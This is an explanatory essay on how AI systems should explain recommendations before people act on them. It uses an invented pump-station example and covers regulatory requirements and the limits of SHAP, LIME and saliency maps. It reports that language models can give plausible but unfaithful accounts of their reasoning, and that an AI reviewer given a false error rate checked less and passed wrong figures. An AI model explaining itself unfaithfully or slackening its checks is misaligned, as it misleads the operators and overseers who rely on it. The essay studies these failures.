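# Explaining AI Recommendations Before Action: Cited Sources and Stated Reasoning in High-Stakes Technical Work

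## What an explanation must do for someone who has to act

AI systems now advise plant operators, clinicians, pilots and network engineers. They recommend an action or a decision, which a person then accepts, changes or rejects. Organisations often want the system to explain its recommendation before anyone acts, using evidence such as a few sentences of reasoning, a chart of the most important inputs or a reference to a manual. Research on how to produce these explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) points out that much of this research began as a way for data scientists to understand and improve their own models. A person with a few minutes to decide needs a different kind of explanation.

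In an invented example, an AI assistant at a pumping station advises the operator to stop a pump because its bearing has been at 92 °C for 12 minutes. The assistant cites revision 4 of the station's procedure, which sets a limit of 90 °C for 10 minutes. It reports both the temperature and revision 4 correctly, but the station has since issued revision 5, which raises the limit to 95 °C, so the reading is no longer a reason to stop the pump.

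The operator might want to know what the model computed, including which readings and documents it used and how they led to the advice to stop. She might want to know why the advice is right, which is more a question about bearings and limits than software. Or she might want to know where to look, meaning which sensor supplied the temperature and which document, revision and clause contain the limit. In the example, only the pointer to the document would let her discover, in about a minute, that the limit is out of date. A complete record of the computation would show that the model used revision 4 and advised stopping, with no malfunction, and the argument for stopping is sound if one accepts the limit.

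Miller (2017) argues in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* that a justification gives the reasons why a decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules, often explained their conclusions by printing the rules they had used. Users found this inadequate, according to the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), and designers turned to justifications. The review warns that justifications can drift towards persuasion. It also holds that whether a text explains anything depends on the reader's knowledge, situation and purpose. A rule trace that satisfies an engineer at a desk may therefore not help an operator working at a pump.

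### Where the advice and its reasons come from

The assistant in the example is a language model connected to a document search. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable weights. Developers set those weights by training the network to predict what comes next in vast amounts of text, then train it further to make its answers useful. The model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adding it to the text. It produces both the recommendation to stop the pump and the reason for stopping it this way, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reason describes how the model arrived at the recommendation.

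Training also fixes the model's knowledge at a certain date, and the training text may never have included a station's internal procedures. The usual remedy is to retrieve documents before answering. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Software first splits a collection of documents into passages and indexes them. For each question, a search program (the retriever) finds passages that seem relevant, and the model writes its answer from the question and those passages. The organisation can update the collection without retraining the model, and the answer can cite the passages. However, the search can return only what is in the index. If the station indexed revision 4 of a procedure and didn't replace it when a newer revision came out, the assistant will reproduce revision 4 accurately and give bad advice.

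Even an accurate citation cannot establish that the cited passage caused the answer, as Tang and colleagues note. The model may have learned a 90 °C limit in training and then attached a source to it. Testing this requires an experiment, such as removing the passage or replacing it with one that contradicts it, and seeing whether the answer changes.

### Faithful, plausible and checkable

Stated reasoning is the text a system gives to justify a recommendation, whether or not the reasons in it produced the recommendation. The assistant's message about the bearing is an example. A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output that a separate step produces afterwards. For example, if the station also ran a numerical fault predictor, another program could review each alarm and attribute part of it to temperature and part to vibration.

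An explanation or citation is faithful if it reflects what influenced the output, and an explanation is plausible if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, illustrate the difference with a text generator that learns from example explanations to explain a model's decisions. Its training rewards resemblance to the examples, so its explanations tend to be convincing but are not guaranteed to match what the model did. Language models have made this problem more pressing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that their fluent but unfaithful explanations can hide a reliance on accidental correlations or on evidence that does not support the answer.

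A supporting citation is one whose source backs the claim it accompanies. A recommendation is checkable if the user can compare its grounds with evidence outside the model in the time available.

The pump advice does well on nearly all of these and is still wrong. It is plausible, its citation supports the claim about the limit in revision 4, and it may well be faithful, if the answer really was based on that revision. But revision 4 is no longer the source of record, the current version that the station treats as authoritative. The operator can catch the error because the advice is checkable. It names a revision number, which she can compare with the one in force. If the assistant had written only that the bearing was above its permitted temperature, it would have made the same mistake and given her nothing to check.

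*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters much less than whether it lets a person verify the advice. In its main example, a program reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. A person given only that report must solve the maze or take the answer on trust. If the program draws the route, the person can check it in seconds by following the line, regardless of how the program found it.

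The check can show that an explanation is wrong without showing that the recommendation is wrong. A line that runs through a wall shows that the drawing is wrong, but another route may still exist. Likewise, finding that revision 4 is out of date removes the assistant's argument for stopping the pump but doesn't show that the pump is safe to run. To determine that, the operator needs to check revision 5 and the temperature trend. Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the program recommends the nearest. They conjecture that drawing only the route to that exit would help very little, and that a person would need the shortest routes to all three. By the same reasoning, an assistant that called stopping the pump better than slowing it or switching to a standby would also have to give grounds for its assessment of those alternatives.

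Jacovi and Goldberg give a case that supports the opposite view. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because the operator can check a sensor and a document, while the judge cannot check a prediction about future events. For the judge, the explanation serves as evidence about the model, and an unfaithful one is false evidence. Faithfulness can be less important for the decision at hand when independent evidence is available, but without such evidence, a convincing explanation that may be unfaithful is a poor reason to act.

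### Operators, developers, auditors and people affected

Faithfulness matters much more to the people who build and maintain the system than to the operator. A developer at the pumping station would want to know why the search returned revision 4, whether it returns old revisions of other procedures, and which kinds of question cause this. Finding out may take days and require a full record of the computation. The answer affects many future recommendations, while the operator only has to decide what to do about one pump.

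In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates "operational explainability", for flight crew and air traffic controllers, from the explainability that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need. Engineers and investigators want to establish how inputs cause outputs, find the model's limits and expose bias in its data. Crew and controllers want to understand and anticipate what the system does, in a form that suits the operation. EASA notes that details of how a model works internally may be very useful to a developer but unintelligible to an end user.

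*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found through interviews with organisations that explanations of single predictions went mostly to machine learning engineers and data scientists, who used them to inspect models before release. Few explanations reached end users. Language models have changed that by giving reasons directly to whoever asks the question, but an operator may still be unable to use the reasons she receives.

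Auditors and regulators review the decision later for compliance. In the invented case, they would want a log of which revision the assistant retrieved, what it recommended and who approved the stop. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that their demand for formality and accountability can conflict with the simplicity that end users want. The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists recourse, or a way to contest the outcome, as what people affected by a decision need, and *Information That Matters* (2024) also links explanations to assigning accountability. A household that lost its water would want to know who was responsible for the stop and would probably care very little about bearing temperatures.

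One text can hardly serve all of them, especially when time is short. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) distinguishes a display, which shows in real time what a system is doing, from an explanation, which looks back at the grounds for an action or recommendation. People under heavy workload generally cannot absorb a long explanation. In the report's judgment, explanations in fast-moving operations mainly improve the user's understanding for next time, while the decision itself depends on the live display. When there is time to read before acting, explanations can affect the decision directly. The station's operator probably has a few minutes, enough to read a sensor trend and one clause of a procedure, and the developer can read the full trace later.

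### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, and the person who checks can also be wrong. We can judge whether checking is worthwhile by comparing two policies: carrying out every recommendation unread, or having the operator review each one first. The station and the figures below are invented, and the money can be in any currency.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | chance that the advice is wrong | 0.05 |
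| d | share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches | 0.8 |
| L | loss from acting on wrong advice | 50,000 |
| r | share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects | 0.05 |
| M | loss from rejecting right advice | 4,000 |
| c | cost of checking one recommendation, delay included | 100 |

Without review, the expected loss per recommendation is p·L. With review, errors that slip through still cost p·(1−d)·L, mistaken rejections cost (1−p)·r·M, and the check itself costs c. Subtracting the losses with review from the loss without it gives

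net value = p·d·L − (1−p)·r·M − c

With the values in the table, this comes to 2,000 − 190 − 100, or 1,710 per recommendation. If the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors (d = 0.4), it falls to 1,000 − 190 − 100, or 710. Review is no longer worthwhile when d drops below about 12%.

With these numbers, each percentage point of d is worth 25, and making the check free would save 100, as much as four points of d. An explanation that halves the cost of checking but makes the operator three percentage points less likely to notice an error loses money, because it saves 50 and loses 75. Reducing mistaken rejections would also help, but by at most 190. An explanation is useful chiefly when it raises d or lowers c. If it lowers d, it does harm unless it saves more elsewhere than the additional missed errors cost.

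In practice, d and c move together. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes, if one is present, is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. With κ at 5 minutes, a check of two and a half minutes catches about 40% of errors and one of eight minutes about 80%, which are the two values of d above. If a link that opens the current procedure at the right clause halves κ, the operator can catch the same 80% in four minutes, or 96% in eight.

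The same model shows how an explanation can lower d. A worker who underestimates the system's error rate will check the same amount or less, and will let through at least as many errors. In Lijo's worked example, the worker believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value. This saves about 12 minutes of measured time per task, but the errors that get through turn the saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A plausible explanation can have the same effect by lowering the reader's estimate of p without changing p. Lijo tested the prediction on an AI reviewer checking business briefs. When told that the drafting system erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The test used one AI model under explicit costs, and experiments with people are needed to learn whether they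 behave the same way.

Whether a check is worthwhile also depends on who bears the loss from an error. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) defines a "verification surplus" with much the same structure as the formula above: the chance that the AI is wrong, times the value of correcting it, times the chance of detection, minus the effort of checking. The paper's version leaves out mistaken rejections, but it includes the effort of redoing the work and the chance that the worker then gets it wrong too, both of which the formula above ignores. In the paper's model, the worker decides how hard to check based on her own gains and losses, while the institution bears the result. Suppose the station's operator would bear only 2,000 of the 50,000 lost in a needless stop. Leaving mistaken rejections aside, a check that takes effort and delay worth 100 to her then brings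 her a benefit of 80, so she has good reason to skip it even if she is careful and doesn't trust the AI too much. A citation that takes her straight to the current limit, and reduces the effort and delay to 50, makes the check worthwhile for her.

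## Deciding what explanation to require

A testable requirement for explanations has to specify who will read the explanation, what she should be able to do with it, how long she has, and which documents and readings she can consult. A tester can then give a recommendation to such a person and see whether she manages the task. If the pumping station's contract only requires the AI assistant to "be explainable", the supplier could print fluent reasoning under each recommendation, and the station would have little ground for complaint if its operators still missed an outdated limit.

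Official texts from medicine, aviation and general AI law supply much of the wording for an explanation requirement, but they differ in legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Its *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how it interprets a statute on software that advises health professionals. Suppliers are bound by the statute but not by the guidance. In Europe, EASA wrote Issue 02 of its concept paper for companies that will seek approval for machine learning in aviation, and describes it as a first set of objectives rather than definitive guidance. The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027.

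These texts go out of date too. The FDA issued one version of its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it on 29 January. EASA has followed Issue 02 of its concept paper with a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, and, in 2026, a proposed Issue 03. Either may renumber or reword the objectives in Issue 02, so a contract that cites an objective by number should also state the issue.

### What the reader should be able to do

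US law treats software intended to help diagnose or treat disease as a medical device unless an exclusion applies. The FDA notes that a law enacted in December 2016 excluded some decision support software. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information such as test results and clinical guidelines, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

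This last condition is useful well beyond medicine because it describes something a person does. The FDA asks for a plain-language summary of the method but not for a trace of the computation. The recommendation should rest on information the professional can understand for herself. In one of the agency's examples, software uses a patient's diagnosis, test results and demographic details to list treatment options for end-stage kidney disease from practice guidelines. A specialist can open the guidelines and compare their criteria with the patient's results. The FDA adds that it helps to show how the software matched the patient's results to the guidelines. A program that measures a suspected nodule on a scan remains a device however good its explanation is, because it fails the condition on images.

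However, the statute's condition concerns what the supplier intends the software to make possible, so a product could arguably meet it even if busy doctors never opened the guidelines. The FDA says developers may sometimes need usability testing, but it sets no pass mark, such as the share of wrong recommendations that a doctor should catch. A station that wants to rely on more than the supplier's intent has to set its own pass mark.

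EASA's objective EXP-12 is closer to being measurable. It treats an explanation as relevant if the recipient can use it to assess whether the decision or action is appropriate. To test this, the station could give operators a mix of right and wrong recommendations, some with explanations and some without, and compare how well they identify the right ones in each case. EXP-11 requires explanations to have a clear and unambiguous form, which EASA takes to mean that the user perceives the explanation correctly, understands it in the context of her task and can act on it.

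Under EXP-10, the applicant (the company seeking approval) assesses the need for explanation separately for each output that matters to the user's task. EASA expects explanations from an assistant that proposes a diversion, but it expects existing cockpit design rules to be enough for a better display of nearby air traffic. By the same reasoning, advice to stop the pump at the pumping station would need an explanation, but a plot of bearing temperature could be shown without one.

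EXP-17 requires the applicant to ensure that the explanation is valid, but EASA doesn't define validity there. It suggests how to demonstrate clarity and relevance, but not validity. "Valid" could mean either that the explanation is faithful or that it gives a sound reason to act, so a contract should specify which meaning applies. The natural choice for the operator is that the cited document supports the claim and is in force, and for the developer, that the explanation is faithful.

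The AI Act sets a weaker requirement than a review of the basis for a recommendation. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a high-risk system must be transparent enough for the organisation using it to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". An operator can interpret "stop the pump, 80% confidence" without being able to check whether the limit it is based on is current.

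### What the software has to supply

To let a professional review the basis, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling provide four things:

1. The purpose of the product, its intended users and the patients it is for.
2. The medical information it needs as input, with plain instructions on how to obtain it, why it is relevant and what quality it must have.
3. A plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm. This covers the general approach, the data and the results of clinical studies, so that the professional can judge whether the data resemble her own patients and where performance is untested.
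4. Information about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing, corrupted or unexpected input values.

The first three items can go in a manual that a doctor reads once. The fourth has to appear with each recommendation, and it probably changes decisions most often. For the pump, it might be a note that the vibration sensor has been offline for an hour, so the advice is based on temperature alone. Under EASA's related objective, EXP-07, the system should compute a level of confidence in its output and include it in explanations as needed. A bare percentage is harder to act on than the note about the sensor, because the operator can check the sensor.

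The FDA also recommends identifying the sources behind a recommendation and making them available to the user, for example clinical guidelines "with the date or version". Complexity and trade secrecy do not justify leaving out this background. The agency's examples of software that recommends drugs or checks for interactions repeatedly refer to the current version of the approved labelling.

A date or version makes an outdated source easier to catch, but it doesn't keep the source up to date. The pump assistant included this information, as the FDA advises, and the operator still had to find out for herself that a newer revision existed. Although the FDA doesn't require it, a station can close this gap by requiring the software to compare each cited revision with the register of procedures in force and display the result.

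EASA lists six kinds of content that might make an explanation relevant: the goal of the action, the assumptions and context of the system's training, its usual way of reasoning, the circumstances it took into account, any trade-off it made (for instance between cost and risk), and its sources. By sources EASA mainly means sources of data. For example, two pilots assessing the weather can get data from the airline's operations staff, a data service or radar. The values and the confidence in them may differ between sources, so both pilots need to know that they are using the same one.

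The pump advice depends on both documents, as in the FDA's example, and measurements, as in EASA's. If the bearing has two temperature sensors and one reads 92 °C while the other reads 84 °C, an accurate citation of the current procedure won't reveal the disagreement. The explanation therefore has to identify the sensor used as well as the clause of the procedure.

Article 13 is less specific about individual recommendations. The instructions it requires must cover the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that may reduce that accuracy, known risks, maintenance and logging. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 doesn't require these instructions to link a particular claim or recommendation to a source.

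### How much time the reader has

The FDA does not accept that a professional can independently review the basis of advice on a critical, time-sensitive task, because she is unlikely to have enough time, and better wording cannot solve this. The agency also expects automation bias to increase in urgent situations, since the user cannot adequately consider other information. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which someone follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because no prompt appeared.

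The guidance gives no limit in minutes or hours, but some of its examples show where urgency affects FDA oversight. The agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on certain software that estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events, but it still oversees the same software if it predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It is also more lenient with software that suggests a care pathway for chronic low back pain than with software that does so for acute back pain after an injury, when a patient may need immediate treatment.

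Software that fails the review condition can still be sold, but it remains a medical device, and its supplier must meet the requirements for devices of that kind, which can include FDA clearance or approval before sale. This is sensible because a doctor who lacks time to examine the basis of the advice is less able to catch errors in it. Protection against error then depends more on evidence that the software itself performs well, so a regulator has reason to examine that evidence.

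Under EASA's EXP-15, the applicant decides when an explanation should arrive, based on how urgent the situation is, what the user needs and how the action affects the operation. EASA gives the example of an AI system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage. Lowered wheels change how the aircraft performs, so the crew needs the information before the system acts, whether or not they have to acknowledge it. Advance notice also avoids startling them. EASA generally favours giving short-term tactical information before the action, while information with long-term consequences can come during it.

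EASA considers real-time explanations neither necessary nor beneficial in time-critical situations. The system can provide the explanation afterwards, either automatically or at the user's request. EXP-16 requires the system to provide an explanation, or more detail, on request. EASA also counts what the crew learned in training as "latent explainability", because pilots who know how a system usually works can supply part of the explanation for its actions themselves.

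The FDA and EASA disagree less than their rules suggest. The FDA is deciding whether human review can help keep software out of device regulation, while EASA is deciding what to show a busy crew. Both conclude, much as the National Academies did, that people can make little use of an explanation they have no time to consider. Training helps only with errors that the crew can recognise quickly, so other errors need another safeguard.

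At the pumping station, an operator has time to open a procedure when a bearing stays a few degrees above its limit for 12 minutes. A loss of lubrication could destroy the bearing in 20 seconds, so the station should leave that case to an automatic trip, which engineers can test in advance. The version of the AI Act on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires oversight measures that suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. It doesn't distinguish cases by how much time is available, so the supplier and the station have to work out how to account for time pressure.

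### Less detail for users who trust the system

The FDA recommends putting the information most relevant to the decision first and making further detail available, so that the user isn't overloaded. EASA arrives at a similar arrangement by combining EXP-13, which covers the level of detail, with a requirement for explanations on request. A novice may need more detail than an expert, and an urgent situation calls for a shorter explanation than a quiet one. EASA accepts that a long explanation takes up attention and a terse one may leave the user without understanding. EXP-14 lets users change the level of detail where a system allows customisation. EASA also describes designers setting a default and systems adapting to the situation within limits fixed in advance.

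EXP-13 adds general trust in the system, a factor that deserves more caution. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept a less detailed explanation, while users with low trust may ask for more detail to build trust and accept the action. This is a plausible description of people, but using it as a design rule would give the users least inclined to check a recommendation the least information to check it with, which may increase automation bias.

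Suppose the assistant has been right 200 times in a row. Operators trust it, and the supplier shortens the display to "Bearing above permitted temperature. Stop pump." The station then issues revision 5, but nobody updates the index. The next recommendation is wrong, and the screen no longer shows the revision number that would have exposed the error. The 200 correct recommendations came from a procedure that was in force at the time, so they are little evidence of how the assistant will perform after the procedure changes.

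EASA's requirement for detail on request helps an operator who already has a doubt, but a trusting operator has no particular reason to ask for the source. EASA's stronger argument for shorter explanations is that long ones take time to read. A system that is very rarely wrong warrants less checking, as the earlier calculation of the value of review implies, provided that users' trust follows the actual error rate. The station can address both points by shortening the prose as operators gain experience, while keeping the reading, the limit and the revision number on the first screen for everyone, since those three items take a second or two to read.

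The agencies probably differ because they have different concerns. EASA worries that crews who don't understand an AI system will distrust it and may even turn it off, while the FDA worries that doctors will follow AI recommendations too readily. EASA also recognises that an explanation need not increase trust, for example when the explanation warns of a malfunction. Testing operators with both right and wrong recommendations addresses both concerns, because it shows how often they reject good advice and accept bad advice.

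Article 14 of the AI Act addresses automation bias by name. It requires suppliers to provide high-risk systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, to disregard or override the output, and to stop the system. Awareness is much harder to test than a stop button, because an operator can define automation bias correctly in a training quiz and still approve a wrong recommendation an hour later. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* discusses how hard this requirement is to enforce in law, and argues that the Act's focus on suppliers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. At the station, the supplier controls the screen, but the station's managers decide how many pumps one operator watches and how much pressure she is under to approve advice quickly.

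### Who is owed an explanation under the AI Act

The Act calls the company that supplies an AI system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. The pumping station would be a deployer. The table below shows how the Act assigns duties for high-risk systems. The wording of the last row comes from the European Commission's *Article 86* page.

| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe |
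|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with clear instructions on its use and limits |
| 14 | Provider, with some measures left to the deployer | The people assigned to oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it |
| 86 | Deployer | A person whom a decision based on the system significantly affects | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |

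Only Article 86 gives anyone a right to an explanation of a particular decision. That explanation comes after the decision, so it may help the affected person contest the outcome, but it cannot help an operator decide whether to act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements, including Articles 13 and 14, because the technical standards and national authorities that companies need for compliance were late. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU already regulates under the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates.

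Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement doesn't mention. Read literally, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. So it is unclear how far anyone can use the right before December 2027.

The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* page is partly out of date. Its answer on the timetable gives the new dates, but its answer on systems already on the market still exempts those sold before 2 August 2026 unless their suppliers significantly modify them. Under the Omnibus, the cut-off is now the date on which the high-risk requirements begin to apply. A compliance assistant that retrieved the outdated answer could cite an official page accurately and still give the wrong date, the same problem as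 in the pump example.

Whether these articles would cover the pumping station depends on what the assistant is for. Annex III includes safety components used in managing and operating water supply, as the Austrian regulator RTR explains. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page says this is because a failure could endanger people and disrupt social and economic life. Under the Omnibus, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency or convenience does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

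An assistant that only finds pages in a manual may fall outside this definition, but one that recommends stopping a pump to prevent damage could well fall inside it, even though a person makes the final decision. The provider determines the intended purpose, so the station should ask the provider to state it in writing before buying the assistant.

If the assistant counts as a safety component of the water supply, the station's operators gain the protection of Articles 13 and 14 from December 2027. Even then, a household that loses its water supply has no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that article excludes the infrastructure systems in Annex III. If the assistant does not count as high-risk, neither the operators nor the household can rely on these articles, and the operators will depend on whatever the contract requires.

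Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to civil aviation, but the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts aviation rules on AI safety components. A company that builds a cockpit assistant will therefore probably face these requirements through aviation law.

### A requirement sheet for the pumping station

The station can now replace "must be explainable" with a page of requirements that its operators and supplier can both test. The figures are invented, and another station would choose its own.

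| Item | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| User | A shift operator who knows the pumps and procedures but not how the model works | Shift operators take the test, without help from the supplier's engineers |
| Time available | Five minutes from when the advice appears. Automatic trips handle faults that need a faster response | Within five minutes, at least nine operators in ten correctly judge whether the reading and the limit support the advice |
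| Claims needing a source | Each reading needs a sensor and a time. Each limit needs a document, revision and clause, and the revision must match the register of procedures in force. A claim that stopping is better than slowing the pump or using the standby needs evidence on those options too | Testers open every source behind 50 recommendations and check that it backs the claim and is current |
| Detail shown first | The proposed action, the reading beside the limit, the source of each, and any missing or doubtful data. Trends and longer reasoning are one tap away | Operators find the revision number without opening another screen |
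| No current source found | The assistant withholds the recommendation, shows the readings and displays a notice naming the missing source. The operator follows the written procedure and calls the duty engineer if needed | Testers remove one document and replace another with a new revision, then check that the notice appears |

The five-minute limit should be based on how long a pump can safely run with each kind of fault. Engineers can estimate that time and subtract the time needed to carry out the action, which leaves the time the operator has for the check. If operators cannot complete the check in that time, the station can simplify the first screen or make the source easier to reach. If they still cannot finish in time, the station should stop counting their review as a safeguard for that kind of fault and rely on automatic protection or a fixed procedure.

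Under this sheet, the assistant would have retrieved revision 4, found revision 5 in the register and withheld its original advice to stop the pump. The operator would have seen a bearing temperature of 92 °C and a notice that the assistant had no current limit. She could then have opened revision 5, found the limit of 95 °C, and kept the pump running while she watched the trend.

Withholding advice can cause harm. If revision 5 had instead lowered the limit to 85 °C, the pump would have needed to stop, and an operator used to receiving prompts might have taken the lack of one as a sign that all was well. This is the error of omission that the FDA describes. The notice should therefore be as prominent as a recommendation and require a response. The station should also count how often the notice appears, because operators who see it ten times a shift will soon learn to dismiss it. If it appears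 that often, the remedy is to repair the document index.

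## Why explanations computed after a prediction can mislead

Many warning systems in technical work produce no written reasoning. A fault predictor at the pumping station might take in a few dozen sensor readings, output the chance that a pump will fail within a day, and sound an alarm if that chance passes a threshold. If the model is a neural network or a combination of several hundred decision trees, nobody can tell why it raised an alarm by inspecting the model itself. The usual remedy is a feature attribution, a post-hoc explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for the prediction. The operator might see a bar chart with a long bar for temperature and a shorter one for vibration.

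She can check the temperature against a gauge, but she can't check the length of the bar against anything outside the model. The chart therefore helps her only if it is faithful to the model and she reads it correctly, and research since 2018 has found problems with both.

### How LIME and SHAP divide the credit

The two best-known attribution methods are LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). Both feed a model altered versions of a case and record how its output changes, so neither needs access to the model's internals.

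Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, describe the procedures. LIME makes many copies of the case, for example by adding random noise to each reading, and runs the predictor on all of them. It then fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum of the readings, to the predictor's outputs. Copies close to the original count for more. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

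Σ π(x′)·[f(x′) − g(x′)]² + Ω(g)

where f is the predictor, x′ is an altered copy, π(x′) is its closeness to the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The weights in g are the attributions.

SHAP uses the Shapley value, a 1953 rule for dividing a group's winnings among its members. SHAP starts from a reference case, such as a pump with normal readings, then switches the readings to their actual values one at a time and measures how much each switch changes the prediction. The change can depend on the order of the switches, so SHAP averages it over all possible orders. These averages, called attributions, always add up to the difference between the actual prediction and the reference prediction.

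An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of switched readings, which is over a million for 20 readings. A version called TreeSHAP computes exact values quickly for models made of decision trees (Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). For other models, software usually estimates the values from a sample, often with another version, KernelSHAP.

### A worked example with two readings

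Suppose the predictor uses only two readings, temperature and vibration. It predicts a failure risk of 0.1 when both are normal, 0.3 when only the temperature is high, 0.2 when only the vibration is high, and 0.8 when both are high. For a pump with both readings high, SHAP can switch them from normal to high in two orders, temperature first or vibration first.

| Order | Temperature adds | Vibration adds |
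|---|---|---|
| Temperature first | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 |
| Vibration first | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The attributions add up to 0.7, the rise in predicted risk from 0.1 to 0.8. An operator who sees a bar of 0.3 for vibration could easily conclude that normal vibration would bring the risk down to 0.5, but the model predicts 0.3 in that case. High temperature alone adds 0.2 and high vibration alone adds 0.1. The other 0.4 appears only when they occur together, and SHAP splits it evenly between them, so the chart doesn't show that most of the increase comes from the combination.

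A second predictor, with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8 for the same four cases, would produce identical bars even though its two readings don't interact. For a pump where only the temperature is high, the first predictor gives a risk of 0.3 and the second gives 0.5.

LIME does no better here. If it weights the four cases equally, the best-fitting sum also gives temperature 0.4 and vibration 0.3. That sum is off by 0.1 in every case, so a tool that displayed the error would at least give users a hint that something was missing. The pump's risk is close to a logical AND. In *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025) report that in their earlier tests on data built from AND and OR rules, no method they analysed captured all the necessary information in every scenario.

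With two readings, the station could display all four risks. If there were dozens, it could show the risk the model predicts when each prominent reading is set to normal, which here is 0.2 for temperature and 0.3 for vibration.

The attributions also depend on the reference case. If the reference is a pump that already runs hot, the starting risk is 0.3, and temperature is assigned 0 and vibration 0.5. Both charts are correct, but they compare the pump with different references, and an operator who doesn't know the reference can't tell which comparison she is looking at. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution relies on such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

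They also point out that when readings tend to rise together, switching them separately creates combinations that rarely occur, and the predictor may have seen few or none of these in training. Filling in realistic values avoids this problem but gives different attributions. Even a perfect attribution describes the predictor, not the bearing. For example, blowing cold air on the temperature sensor would lower the predicted risk without making the pump any less likely to fail.

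### Saliency maps that ignore the model

For images, an attribution is usually a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. The station's staff might see one if they used a thermal camera to spot overheating parts. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly.

Gradients can miss an important input. Sarpong and Commey describe a model with output 1 − e^(−5x). As x goes from 0 to 1, the output climbs from 0 to 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034. A gradient taken there would make x look almost irrelevant, although x produced the whole score. Integrated Gradients, a later method, corrects this by adding up slopes along a path from a reference input. SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and other variants aim for cleaner or coarser pictures.

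In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a model has learned by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random values, layer by layer from the output end. A map that reflects the model's learning should change a lot as the weights are replaced. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps did, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, and from a combination of it with Grad-CAM, did not change however many layers the researchers randomized. With Integrated Gradients, the signs of the attributions soon became unrelated to the originals, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture.

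In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. On new images these networks did no better than chance, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit had informed the answer. Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any trained model, so a map can look convincing simply because it outlines the object in the picture.

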